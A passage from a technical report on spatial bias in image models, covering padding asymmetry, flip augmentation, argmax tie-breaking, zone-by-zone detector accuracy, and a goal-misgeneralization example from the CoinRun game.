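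Location cues may do more harm when training data are scarce. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with only 50 images per category. Accuracy was 26.4% with ordinary padding and 31.1% with the wider margin. With plenty of data, the two performed about equally. Chance imbalances are larger in small samples, so a network has more accidental patterns to learn.

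Zheng and colleagues found evidence that position alone doesn't explain why detectors do worse near the border. They cut 14,976 objects out of test photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3 × 3 grid on a black background. The detector was not most accurate in the central cell. However, this test could easily miss a spatial prior, because they measured average precision separately in each cell. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, which doesn't change if the same amount is added to every score in a cell. A detector could therefore score objects higher on the left than on the right and still be equally accurate in the left and right cells.

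### An asymmetry that balanced data cannot remove

Padding can also affect the left and right sides of an image differently, even if the training data are balanced. This happens when a layer shrinks the image by moving its filter two columns at a time (a stride of 2).

Padding a 224-column image with one column on each side gives 226 columns, numbered 0 to 225 from left to right. A filter three columns wide that moves two columns at a time covers columns 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, and so on, ending with columns 222 to 224. Another step would take it past the edge, so it covers the left padding (column 0) but never the right (column 225).

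With an image 225 columns wide, the right padding is column 226. The filter's last stop covers columns 224, 225 and 226, so the filter now covers the padding on both sides.

The width also determines whether the layer can be flip-equivariant. At width 224, the filter's center stops at every odd column from 1 to 223. Mirroring the image moves the content of column 1 to column 224, where the center never stops, so even a symmetric filter would give slightly different results for the image and its mirror image. At width 225, the center stops at every odd column from 1 to 225, and mirroring maps odd columns onto odd columns.

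The imbalance repeats as the network shrinks the image further. A width of 224 becomes 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, so every shrinking layer receives an even width. A width of 225 becomes 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so every shrinking layer receives an odd width. Alsallakh and colleagues show that networks with five such layers, including the common ResNet and MobileNet, need a width and height of the form 32a + 1, where a is a whole number, to apply padding evenly. The usual training size of 224 × 224 doesn't meet this condition.

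During training at that size, filters process zeros at the left and top more often than at the right and bottom. In three ResNet models, Alsallakh and colleagues found clearly lopsided average filters near the shrinking layers. Retraining at 225 × 225 strongly reduced this asymmetry. Accuracy also rose slightly in all five networks they tested, for example from 75.65% to 76.01% in ResNet-50. They enlarged the images by adding pixels of a constant value on a randomly chosen side, so the larger images contained no new information.

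The traffic-light detector shows how serious padding effects can be. It would find a small traffic light in one video frame but miss it in the next, after the car had moved forward and the light had shifted slightly in the image. Alsallakh and colleagues traced the failures to a horizontal band near the top of the frame, where border effects raised the score for "background". In one scene, a clearly visible light inside the band scored only 7%, but moving the image up or down made the light detectable. This is a vertical bias rather than a left-right one.

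Replacing the zeros with mirrored pixels from the edge of each feature map removed the blind band. Detection was still harder near the right and bottom borders, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to uneven padding caused by the input size. They recommend choosing a size that avoids uneven padding, both in training and in use, and considering alternatives to zeros.

### Does training alone produce flip equivariance?

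Flip augmentation mirrors a random subset of the training images, usually half, which makes objects equally common on both sides. The spatial prior in the best score then favors neither side, but the trained network may not learn that score.

A short argument shows what augmentation can achieve. For any network f, define a twin that mirrors the image, runs f and mirrors the result back. If the training set contains every image in both orientations, f and its twin have the same training loss. The average of their scores,

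h(x) = [f(x) + M f(Mx)]/2,

is exactly flip-equivariant, and under cross-entropy its loss is no higher than theirs. A side preference therefore brings no benefit on such data. But h combines two runs of f, and a single network may be unable to reproduce it, especially if its input size makes the padding uneven. Training may also stop before the preference has disappeared.

According to *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), most proofs that augmentation produces equivariance cover linear models or averages over many separately trained networks, and few cover the kind of individual network people use.

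There also seem to be few direct measurements of how well large, recent networks learn flip equivariance, so the closest evidence concerns other transformations. *SEIS* (2026) compared ResNets trained with and without affine augmentation, which applies geometric changes such as shifts and rotations. The networks trained with it kept more equivariance in their deeper layers. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, a 2026 paper on models of fluid flow, errors in rotation equivariance fell as the number of training examples grew, even without augmentation. The improvement was weaker for flow near a wall than in the middle of the channel.

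Ordinary photographs differ statistically from their mirror images, so more data would probably not have the same effect on them. Without flip augmentation, a larger dataset would help a network learn those differences more precisely.

Building the symmetry into a network may work better than relying on training to find it. Bökman and colleagues do this in the first layer with two kinds of filters, one whose response stays the same when the image is mirrored and one whose response changes sign. *Quick ViTs* (2025) tested transformers with built-in symmetry under flips and quarter turns. Replacing the constrained first layer with one that was free to learn any mapping, including an equivariant one, lowered accuracy. This suggests that the constraint helps, but the comparison didn't measure how close the free version came to equivariance.

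Augmentation can leave sizable errors, as it did in the two programs for locating body joints that Yang and Patras tested. Large-scale training hasn't removed the left-right signal from DINOv2 or DINOv3 either. Some of the features that Pawlowsky and colleagues examined were almost pure ramps across the image, regardless of its content. These features are not flip-equivariant, because mirroring the input doesn't reverse the ramp. A detector built on them could still be neutral if its later layers didn't use the ramp, or used it only to measure distance from the center. A mirror test on the detector's final output would show whether it is neutral.

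## Why does the preference appear on some test layouts and not on others?

A side preference adds a small amount to the score of whatever is on one side, so it can change a model's choice only when the competing scores differ by less than that amount. If every test image has one obvious answer, a model with a side preference can still choose correctly every time.

### A 60/40 example

Take an invented detector whose training images had 60% of the objects on the left and 40% on the right. It has to choose the side that contains the main object. Like the detector with the lowest training loss, it adds a spatial prior to the evidence from the image content. The prior gives the left an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. If d is the evidence for the left minus the evidence for the right, the detector chooses left when

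d + 0.405 > 0.

One clear object provides evidence of 6 for its own side. The sum is 6.405 if the object is on the left and −5.595 if it is on the right, so the detector chooses correctly in both cases. These sums correspond to probabilities of 99.8% for the left object and 99.6% for the right one, so the prior barely changes the detector's confidence.

With two identical objects, d is 0 and the sum is 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% probability for the left. Argmax takes the higher score no matter how small its lead, so the detector chooses left on every such image rather than on 60% of them.

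Most pairs of objects are not identical. Suppose that d varies from image to image, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that neither side has better content on average. The detector then chooses left in about 66% of images. In about 16%, the right object has the stronger evidence but loses because its lead is smaller than 0.405. The result depends heavily on how much the pairs differ:

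| Standard deviation of d | Share of images in which left wins |
|---|---|
| 0 (identical objects) | 100% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 52% |

The prior is the same in every row, so two testers could report 52% and 95% for the same detector, and both figures would be correct for the images each tester used.

The example assumes that the effects of the prior and the evidence add together. *DO-Bench* (2026) offers some support for this in vision-language models. It strengthened misleading text in the prompt step by step, at three levels of visual evidence, and recorded how often the models missed an object. The three curves, one for each level of evidence, were roughly parallel for most models, so better evidence reduced misses by about the same amount however strong the misleading text was. But the prior in that test came from text, and a prior about location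 might behave differently.

### Why accuracy misses it

Suppose a test set has 950 images with one clear object and 50 with two identical objects. In each of the 50, an annotator has marked one object as the main subject, the left one 25 times and the right one 25 times. The 60/40 detector is correct on all 950 single-object images. It always chooses the left object in a pair, so it is correct on 25 of the 50 pairs, and its overall accuracy is 97.5%. A detector that always chose the right-hand object would score the same, and one that chose at random would score the same on average.

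An uneven test set can raise the score of a detector that has the preference. If the annotator marked the left object in 30 of the 50 pairs, matching the training data, the 60/40 detector would score 98.0%, while the coin-tosser would still score 97.5%. This could easily happen, because developers often take test images from the same source as training images.

Near-ties lower accuracy if there is a correct answer. For the pairs with a standard deviation of 1, if the object with the stronger evidence is always the correct one, the detector is right about 84% of the time. It finds every correct object on the left but only 69% of those on the right. You can tell from the overall figure that something is wrong, but not that all the errors favor the left.

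### Argmax bias

Yee and colleagues introduced the term "argmax bias" for the effect of a program always choosing the option with the top score. Even when two people's scores are almost equal, everyone who uploads the picture gets the same crop, and popular pictures spread that crop widely. They suggest sampling as one alternative, which means choosing each option with the probability that the model gives it. They left measuring the bias precisely to later work.

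In the 60/40 example with two identical objects, sampling would choose left 60% of the time, and argmax always does. With a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 58% and 66%. With one clear object, argmax makes no errors, while sampling picks the wrong side in up to 0.4% of cases. Argmax thus amplifies the preference most when the content provides the least evidence about which side to choose. It doesn't create the preference, though, because sampling still chooses left for 60% of identical pairs.

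*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for calibrated classifiers, whose probabilities match how often each answer is correct. Argmax bias is largest when the input carries no information, because the classifier then always gives the most common answer. The bias is zero for a perfect classifier. In between, it can't exceed the classifier's average error, which is the average probability it assigns to wrong answers. If the 60/40 detector had no evidence, it would choose left 40 percentage points too often, which is below its average error of 48 points.

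Dong and colleagues also proved that argmax gives the highest accuracy if the probabilities are the best possible, which explains why developers use it. In North Carolina voter records, the number of African-American voters was 28.2% lower under a commercial vendor's argmax labels than in the voters' own reports. Dong and colleagues attribute 11.9 percentage points of this gap to argmax and the rest to poorly calibrated probabilities. Sampling would have avoided the argmax part but lowered the accuracy of individual labels from 84.4% to 77.6%.

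A detector that uses argmax won't necessarily choose left in every close case. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) cites earlier work in which some models that take the top answer still behaved like samplers. This could happen here if small differences between the two objects, such as a shadow or a slight turn of the head, moved the scores by more than the prior does. A test with two copies of the same object removes most of these differences.

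### When the scores are exactly equal

A program's rule for breaking ties can make an unbiased model appear to prefer the left. The *argmax* functions in NumPy, PyTorch and NVIDIA's software all return the first of several equal maxima. By default, NumPy searches a two-dimensional map as if its rows were joined end to end, so it returns the maximum in the topmost row that contains one, and the leftmost if that row contains several. If two peaks are equal but the right one is a row higher, NumPy returns the right one.

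The tie-breaking rule can change between software versions. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6 found that `argmax` returned the index of the last of four equal values. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. An update could therefore have reversed the side a program favored in ties, with no change to the model.

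Exact ties between scores are rare, but rounding makes them more common. If a program stores saliency scores between 0 and 1 as whole numbers from 0 to 255, then 0.7012 and 0.7020 both become 179. A blank image can also produce equal scores over a large area. Yee and colleagues point out that any fixed rule for breaking ties selects the same point every time, so repeating the test doesn't help. A tester has to look at the scores to tell a tie from a learned preference.

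### Layouts that expose the preference

The most direct test uses two equal objects placed far apart. Because the evidence for each object is equal, position decides the result. Cropping programs need the distance because a crop that contains both objects doesn't show which one scored higher. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that people testing Twitter's cropping tool in 2020 left a large white space between two faces to force a choice, and that others quickly copied the layout. Both objects should also be equally far from the middle, so that a center bias can't decide the result.

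Researchers also use identical options to test for position bias outside vision. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) had language models compare a text with itself, so any verdict except a tie could only come from the order of presentation. The models also had to pick one of four different texts, shown in an order almost unrelated to their quality. One model chose the first text in 67.5% of cases and another chose the last in 44.6%, compared with the 25% expected if order made no difference.

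Most detectors report every box whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so they don't have to choose between two objects. If an image shows two clear dogs, the detector reports both, and the output doesn't show the preference. Weak or blurred objects can reveal it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, which corresponds to a score of 0, and a blurred dog on the right scores −0.2. Its confidence is 45%, so the detector drops it. The same dog on the left would score 0.205, giving it a confidence of 55%, and the detector would report it.

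A formula by Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, shows how the effect grows as the evidence gets weaker. It describes a classifier that makes the best possible guess between two classes from noisy measurements. Let p be the share of the more common class and D the distance between the average measurements of the two classes, in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The classifier chooses the more common class with frequency

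1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln[p/(1 − p)]/D.

If the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right" and p is 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Separation D | Share of "left" answers | Left objects found | Right objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (clear) | 60% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 62% | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 29% |
| 0.25 (very blurred) | 95% | 96% | 7% |

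As blurring increases, the classifier finds fewer of the objects on the right. Its success rate on the left first falls, then recovers because it ends up answering "left" almost every time.

A real detector trained on a small dataset could learn an advantage greater than 0.405. Leino and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on few examples give too much weight to weak cues, and position is a weak cue in 60/40 data.

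Blurring an object also makes its surroundings more important. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) notes that context can sometimes support a decision better than the object itself, especially when the object is hard to see. A test that compares blurred objects on the left and right therefore needs matching backgrounds. Otherwise, having a road on one side and a lawn on the other could cause a difference in results between the sides.

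A cropping program is more likely to have to choose between two faces when the image is long and narrow. A square crop covers 75% of the width of an ordinary 4:3 photograph, enough to include two small faces at one quarter and three quarters of the width. In an image three times as wide as it is high, the crop covers a third of the width and cannot include both. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane used 3 × 1 grids of faces, which have this elongated shape, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. A left-right test needs a wide image, because a tall one tests for a preference between top and bottom. If a detector squeezes wide images into a square before processing them, this may weaken the evidence.

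Even a clear object can get the lower score if it appears where training images almost never had one. The prior outweighs evidence of 6 when one side had more than e⁶, or about 403, times as many training objects as the other. The content score may also suffer because the network has had almost no training with the object in that place. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested many network designs and found that all but one lacked built-in invariance to an object's location. All of them could learn it, but further training could disrupt it.

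### An agent that learned to go right

A well-known example of position overriding a clearly visible object involves a game-playing agent rather than a detector. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the coin always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the agent did not have to learn the difference.

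The coin had always been next to the end wall, so the agent could also have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued rightward through it every time.

The agent's score on the altered levels did not make the problem obvious. In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a more direct check, in which an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was picking up coins that happened to be in its way.

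A little variety in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent followed the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough. More variety was needed in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

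"Right" in CoinRun is a direction of travel through a level, so we can't use these results to estimate how strong a detector's side preference will be. The 2% result also depends on how training works. A CoinRun agent that ignores a misplaced coin loses the reward for that level. A detector trained on 60/40 data, however, still lowers its average loss by favoring the left, even though it already has examples from both sides.

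## How unevenly do object detectors perform across the image, and is the training data the cause?

Published detectors are clearly less accurate near the border of an image than in the middle. Differences between left and right are usually smaller, and accuracy is higher on the left in some datasets and on the right in others. Most of the measurements come from Zheng and colleagues, who developed a way to score a detector separately in each part of the image.

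To calculate zone precision (ZP), an evaluator divides the image into zones, keeps only the annotated objects and detections whose centers lie in one zone, and calculates average precision (AP) from those as usual. If a single zone covers the whole image, its ZP is the ordinary AP.

### Accuracy from the border to the center

For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues divided each image into four nested rings and a central rectangle. The outermost ring takes up a tenth of the width on either side and a tenth of the height at the top and bottom. It covers 36% of the image, while the central rectangle covers only 4%. They scored 13 trained detectors on COCO, and these five give the range:

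| Detector | AP | Outermost ring | Second ring | Third ring | Fourth ring | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| GFocal, larger network | 46.1 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 49.3 |

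All 13 detectors scored lowest in the outermost ring and highest in the center. DETR and the smaller GFocal have the same overall AP, but DETR scores 15.9 points lower at the border than in the center, compared with 12.7 for GFocal. GFocal makes a prediction at every point of a dense grid, while DETR uses attention to produce a small set of boxes. Other detectors that output a small set of boxes were also more uneven than most dense detectors. Zheng and colleagues suspect that attention favors central objects, but they did not test this.

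AP is a poor measure when detecting objects is equally important everywhere in the image, as it is for a fire alarm that watches a whole room. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) weighted each zone's score by the zone's area. On this measure, GFocal scored 35.7 and DETR 35.3.

Objects near the border also tend to be smaller. A box centered within a tenth of the image width from the left edge can span at most a fifth of the image width without extending past the edge. To test whether size explains the gap, Zheng and colleagues compared only objects of similar area. GFocal, Cascade R-CNN and Deformable DETR still scored more than 10 points higher in the center than in the outermost ring, so size is not the main cause.

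Comparing a zone's score with the overall AP is less reliable than comparing zones with each other. GFocal's AP on COCO is higher than its score in every zone except the center, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that detectors perform worse than their AP in 96% of the image. The zone boundaries probably account for some of this gap. If a prediction error puts a box's center just across a boundary, the object counts as missed in one zone and the box as a false detection in the other. One detector in the group's earlier paper scored 42.8 on the left half and 44.5 on the right half, but 49.3 on the whole image.

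Geometry also affects how scores vary across the image. In that earlier paper, leaving out only the central 1% of the image area lowered GFocal's score on another dataset from 51.9 to 46.7. An object that spans 90% of the frame's width and height must have its center in that 1%, and such large objects are usually easy to find.

### Accuracy from left to right

Zheng and colleagues also scored GFocal in five vertical strips, which, unlike the rings, can show a performance gap between left and right. The strip scores are the most direct left-right figures available for ordinary detectors. They cover COCO, PASCAL VOC (an older collection of photographs with 20 object categories), and three smaller datasets built for particular applications.

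| Dataset | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right | Share of variance from left-right differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 38.2 | 46.7 | 55.5 | 45.1 | 42.9 | 8% |
| COCO | 35.0 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 1% |
| Face masks | 63.4 | 68.3 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.4 | 15% |
| Fruit | 72.2 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 13% |
| Helmets | 54.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 82% |

The last column uses the split of b(u) into a symmetric part and a part that changes sign between the sides. This split divides the variance of the five scores into a share due to distance from the middle and a share due to differences between matching left and right strips. On COCO, almost all the variation is between the middle and the edges, and the two outer strips differ by only 0.9 points.

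Helmets are the exception, with the score falling from 54.0 at the far left to 47.3 at the far right and the middle strip among the lowest. On VOC, GFocal scores 4.7 points higher at the far right than at the far left, but 1.6 points higher just left of the middle than just right of it. It scores higher at the far right on three of the five datasets and at the far left on the other two, so it does not generally do better on one side.

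None of these gaps proves that the detector treats the sides differently, because each strip contains different objects. If the helmet pictures showed more distant or partly hidden workers on the right, even a flip-equivariant detector would score lower there. The mix of categories could also matter. AP gives every category equal weight, so a category with few objects in a strip can change that strip's score considerably. Running the detector on a mirrored copy of the test set as well would separate its effect from that of the objects.

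Small gaps may also be partly due to chance. The group's two papers both evaluate GFocal on VOC and report similar overall APs, 52.2 and 51.9, but the outermost ring scored 34.3 in one and 31.5 in the other, and the center scored 56.1 and 52.8. If scores can move by about three points between two evaluations of the same design, we can learn very little from the 0.9-point difference on COCO, and even the 4.7-point difference on VOC needs confirmation.

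Zheng and colleagues found more variation from top to bottom than from left to right on all five datasets. On the helmet data, the variance among five horizontal strips was 30.5, compared with 6.4 among the vertical ones. This is plausible, since gravity gives most scenes a top and a bottom but no natural left or right.

### Where the objects are in COCO and VOC

If detectors do worse near the border because training images contain too few objects there, accuracy should follow the density of objects, which several measurements show is uneven. In *HiddenObjects*, Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues (2026) compared where box centers fall in several datasets and found them strongly concentrated near the middle in COCO, VOC and the detection part of ImageNet. They were less centered in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes.

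Wloka and Tsotsos, in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, mapped the area that objects cover instead of counting their centers. They resized the images in COCO's 2017 validation set to a common square and added up the outlines of all annotated objects. Coverage was highest just below the center, low along the border, and lowest in the upper corners. The map shows a center bias and a vertical asymmetry, but they report no comparison of the left and right halves.

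Many detectors are also trained on a second dataset of mostly centered objects, because developers start from a network already trained to classify objects in ImageNet. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that objects in classification datasets are mostly near the middle of the image. It cites an experiment that enlarged images from two difficult test sets and cropped them at many positions, and the central crop gave the highest accuracy. That experiment tested classifiers, and how much of the bias passes on to a detector is unknown.

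Generated images can reproduce the same uneven placement. Schouten and colleagues used an image generator to insert objects into photographs at about a thousand positions each and kept the attempts in which a detector recognized the object. The accepted positions were spread more evenly than object positions in COCO or VOC, but benches were still mostly at the bottom center, although a bench could stand anywhere on the ground. The researchers attribute this to the web photographs the generator was trained on.

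Zheng and colleagues divided VOC test images into 121 rectangles to check whether detectors are more accurate where there are more objects. The score in each rectangle correlated with the number of objects there at every overlap requirement they tried (linear correlation above 0.3, rank correlation above 0.45). The helmet data also fit this pattern. Heads and helmets are mostly in the upper part of those images, and GFocal scored slightly lower in the central rectangle (47.8) than in the ring around it (50.6).

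These correlations are moderate and have other possible explanations. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports that the objects missed by YOLOv11 and EfficientDet on COCO are concentrated in regions far from the camera. A zone with many distant objects would get a low score even if the detector's accuracy did not depend on position. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the training.

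### Training with objects on only one side

In their earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues ran such an experiment, which concerned left and right. They trained four GFocal detectors on VOC, varying only which objects counted as positive examples. During training, such a detector makes predictions at thousands of points. Each annotated object normally supplies several positive samples, which are points where the correct answer is the object instead of background.

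One detector got no positive samples from objects whose centers were in the left half of the image, and another got none from the right half. The other two got exactly one positive sample per object on one side, the left for one detector and the right for the other, with normal sampling on the opposite side. All four trained with random horizontal flips with probability 0.5, so an object from the left of a photograph still served as a normal example whenever a flip moved it to the right. As a result, no detector lacked examples of any kind of object, but the detectors differed in where those examples appeared in the image.

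Zheng and colleagues then tested each detector on the original test images and on mirrored ones. The left and right columns refer to the objects' sides in the original images.

| Training | Test images | Left objects | Right objects | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No left-half objects | Original | 28.9 | 42.0 | 40.9 |
| No left-half objects | Mirrored | 42.3 | 28.8 | 40.8 |
| One sample per left-half object | Original | 42.8 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
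| One sample per left-half object | Mirrored | 45.0 | 41.7 | 49.5 |
| No right-half objects | Original | 42.8 | 27.2 | 40.5 |
| No right-half objects | Mirrored | 27.6 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| One sample per right-half object | Original | 45.7 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| One sample per right-half object | Mirrored | 42.0 | 45.3 | 49.0 |

The detector trained without left-half examples scored 13.1 points lower on the left than on the right. Mirroring the images raised the score for objects originally on the left from 28.9 to 42.3, because they now appeared on the right. The detector's weakness therefore depends on which side of the frame an object is on. Zheng and colleagues also moved a picture of a cat across the image and found that the detector's response was weak on the untrained side and recovered once the cat reached the other side.

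Overall AP does not reveal which side of the image a detector is weak on. The detector trained without left-half objects and the one trained without right-half objects have opposite weaknesses, but they score 40.9 and 40.5 on the whole image.

The mirrored tests also separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the objects. Averaged over original and mirrored images, scores for left and right objects differ by less than one point for each of the four detectors. The two halves of the VOC test set are therefore about equally hard, although the outermost strips may not be. Averaged the same way, the left side's disadvantage is 13.3 points with no left-half samples but 2.5 points with one sample per object. The right side's disadvantage falls from about 15 points to 4.0.

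Zheng and colleagues conclude that uneven sampling causes severe spatial bias. Their experiment shows that a detector can learn such a bias from its training alone, even when objects look the same on both sides. But the experiment is extreme, because no ordinary dataset has an empty half, and objects without positive samples were still visible in the training images. Detectors usually treat unlabeled regions as background during training. If this one did, it lacked examples on that side and also learned to reject objects there. The gaps were much smaller with one sample per object, which suggests that a mild imbalance, such as 55% of objects on one side, would have a small effect on accuracy.

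### Moving objects around a grid

The group's later paper concludes instead that position does not cause the gap between center and border. On the 3 × 3 grid of 14,976 objects cut out of VOC test photographs, GFocal did worst in the central cell, where it should have done best if position were the cause. An earlier study by other researchers found a drop near the border after shifting 100 images, but Zheng and colleagues did not see that pattern in their much larger sample.

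They then averaged the detector's internal features inside each annotated object's box into a single list of numbers. They called objects central if their centers were in the middle half of the image both horizontally and vertically, and compared the averages for each category and size range. In both VOC and COCO, test objects were more similar to training objects from the same region, central or border, than to those from the other region.

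When the researchers put the central and border objects on separate grids, the detector did better on the central ones wherever they were placed, in all five datasets. This suggests that detectors do worse near the border because the objects there look different and the training data contain fewer of them.

Zheng and colleagues describe the difference in appearance as imperceptible to people, but some of it may have ordinary causes. The frame often cuts off objects at the border, and photographers focus on their subject, so things beside it may be blurred or partly hidden. Zheng and colleagues name blur and occlusion as possible factors but could not measure them, because detection datasets rarely record either.

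The grid is also a limited test of position. It does not detect a preference that raises all the scores in a cell equally. Its cells are 200 pixels wide, so an object in the middle of an outer cell may be too far from the edge for border effects to reach it. The black background also removes the surrounding cues that a detector would normally combine with position.

### Can both explanations be right?

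In the same later paper, Zheng and colleagues report an experiment that seems to support the earlier explanation. They made the requirement for positive samples stricter in one zone, so the detector got fewer of them from objects there. The gap between center and border widened when they did this near the border and reversed when they did it in the center, so the detector did better near the border. The group also proposes reweighting the training toward the border, which narrows the original gap.

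This is consistent with the grid result. Border objects differ from central ones in both position and appearance, so when their training signal is weakened, the detector could learn less about that part of the frame or less about how such objects look. Either would lower the border score. Zheng and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by testing the weakened detectors on the grid, but they report no such test.

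Uneven training data is a cause in both papers, but they disagree about what the network learns from it. The four detectors learned a weakness tied to position because flips had made appearance equal on both sides, so position was the only difference left to learn. In ordinary training, appearance and position vary together, and the border has at least a few examples. The small gaps with one sample per object suggest that a few examples can prevent most of the positional weakness. If so, the remaining center-border gap would come mainly from appearance, as the grid experiment suggests.

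If objects look different on the left and right of the training images, a detector trained without flip augmentation could become better on one side. For example, a detector trained on the Paris street scenes might be better at whichever view of a car is more common, and therefore better on one side. Flip augmentation prevents this by giving both sides the same mix of appearances.

Neither paper rules out padding as another cause. Zheng and colleagues replaced the padding in GFocal's final layers with a version that lets every filter weight pass over every pixel. On COCO, the gap between the center and the outermost ring shrank from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but only because AP fell more at the center than at the border. Overall AP fell from 40.1 to 38.6. They didn't change the padding in the rest of the network, so the test gives little evidence of how much padding contributes in total.

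### Keeping the scene and moving the frame

A test of how position affects detection should keep the object and its surroundings the same and change only where the object appears in the frame. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) proposed doing this by shifting the test images and measuring how much AP changes. Shifts of only a few pixels can show whether a detector is stable, but not how its performance at the border compares with its performance at the center.

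Wloka and Tsotsos used much larger shifts. They took 34 high-resolution photographs of scenes without COCO objects and pasted in one object at a time where it might plausibly appear, such as a plane in the sky. They then cropped each picture to an 800 × 800 pixel window, moving the window to put the object near the border or the center without changing its surroundings. The objects came from 14 COCO categories, and 3,980 combinations of object and background in four sizes gave 15,920 test pictures. They tested a standard pretrained version of Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that detects and outlines objects.

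Small objects were harder to detect near the border and hardest in the corners. The share of 40-pixel-long objects that the detector found, under any label, was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower within 75 pixels of the border, a band that covers about a third of the window. The drop at the border was 7 to 10 points for 64-pixel objects. For 96-pixel objects it was only 2 to 3 points, and about 6 in the corners. For 144-pixel objects it almost disappeared.

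These objects were whole even when they touched the edge, so truncation can't explain the drop. A difference in appearance can't explain it either, because detection of the same object improved when the window moved. Position therefore matters here, at least for small objects close to the edge. This is compatible with the grid experiment if its objects were large enough or far enough from the border.

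Wloka and Tsotsos attribute the drop to padding, but they did not retrain the network with another kind of padding. The training data could also be the cause, because their density map shows few COCO objects near the border and the network might have learned to expect few there. Retraining the same network with different padding, and again with evenly placed objects, would help to separate these causes.

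They found no significant difference between objects placed near the left border and objects placed near the right, so they combined the two sides in their results. This is stronger evidence about left and right than the strips, because the test controlled the objects and their surroundings. But it covers one detector, and they don't report the size of the difference, so they could have missed a small one. The test also measured whether the detector found a single object, and a slight side preference might appear only when two equal objects compete.

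### Tests of newer detectors

More recent detectors learn from much larger image collections and can search for whatever a user describes in words. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo, along with the older Faster R-CNN. The study used an image generator to replace objects on roads with unusual ones, such as mixtures of randomly chosen things.

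One experiment repeatedly replaced the object in each of 179 street scenes with different ones in the same place. Misses recurred in the same scenes, and misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between versions of the dataset made with different generator settings. The object's identity seemed to matter less than the scene or the object's position in it.

To separate the two, Mütze and colleagues chose several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, placing one object at a random point on the road in each copy. The objects that Grounding DINO missed formed distinct clusters. In one scene, it had great difficulty in the lower right corner and missed more objects in the upper left of the road. Scenes that had seemed difficult had areas where it found nearly every object. The clusters remained when every object was a robot.

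The clusters' locations varied with the scene, the detector and the wording of the request. A fixed preference for the left or right would have kept them on the same side. Much of the effect probably comes from the object's surroundings, such as the road surface or the lighting, because moving the object also changed its surroundings, unlike in Wloka and Tsotsos's test. The pasted area was also the same size everywhere, so distant objects would have looked unnaturally large.

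Mütze and colleagues did not average the misses over many scenes to check whether a left-right difference remained. There seem to be no published left-right figures for detectors released in 2025 or 2026, and older results can't replace them, because even detectors with the same AP differed considerably in how unevenly they performed across the image.

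## Why can a saliency model not be assumed neutral?

A saliency model predicts where people look. If viewers look at the middle or the left of a picture more than its content would explain, an accurate model has to reproduce that bias. A detector doesn't, because whether a dog is in the picture doesn't depend on where people look. The saliency model's bias becomes a problem when someone uses its predictions for another purpose, such as deciding which of two people to keep in a photograph.

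### How designers build in center bias

Many saliency models have a separate component for center bias. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, describe a model in which a network first gives each location u a score s(u) for the content there. The model then adds a term for the location itself:

log p(u) = s(u) + w log c(u) − log Z

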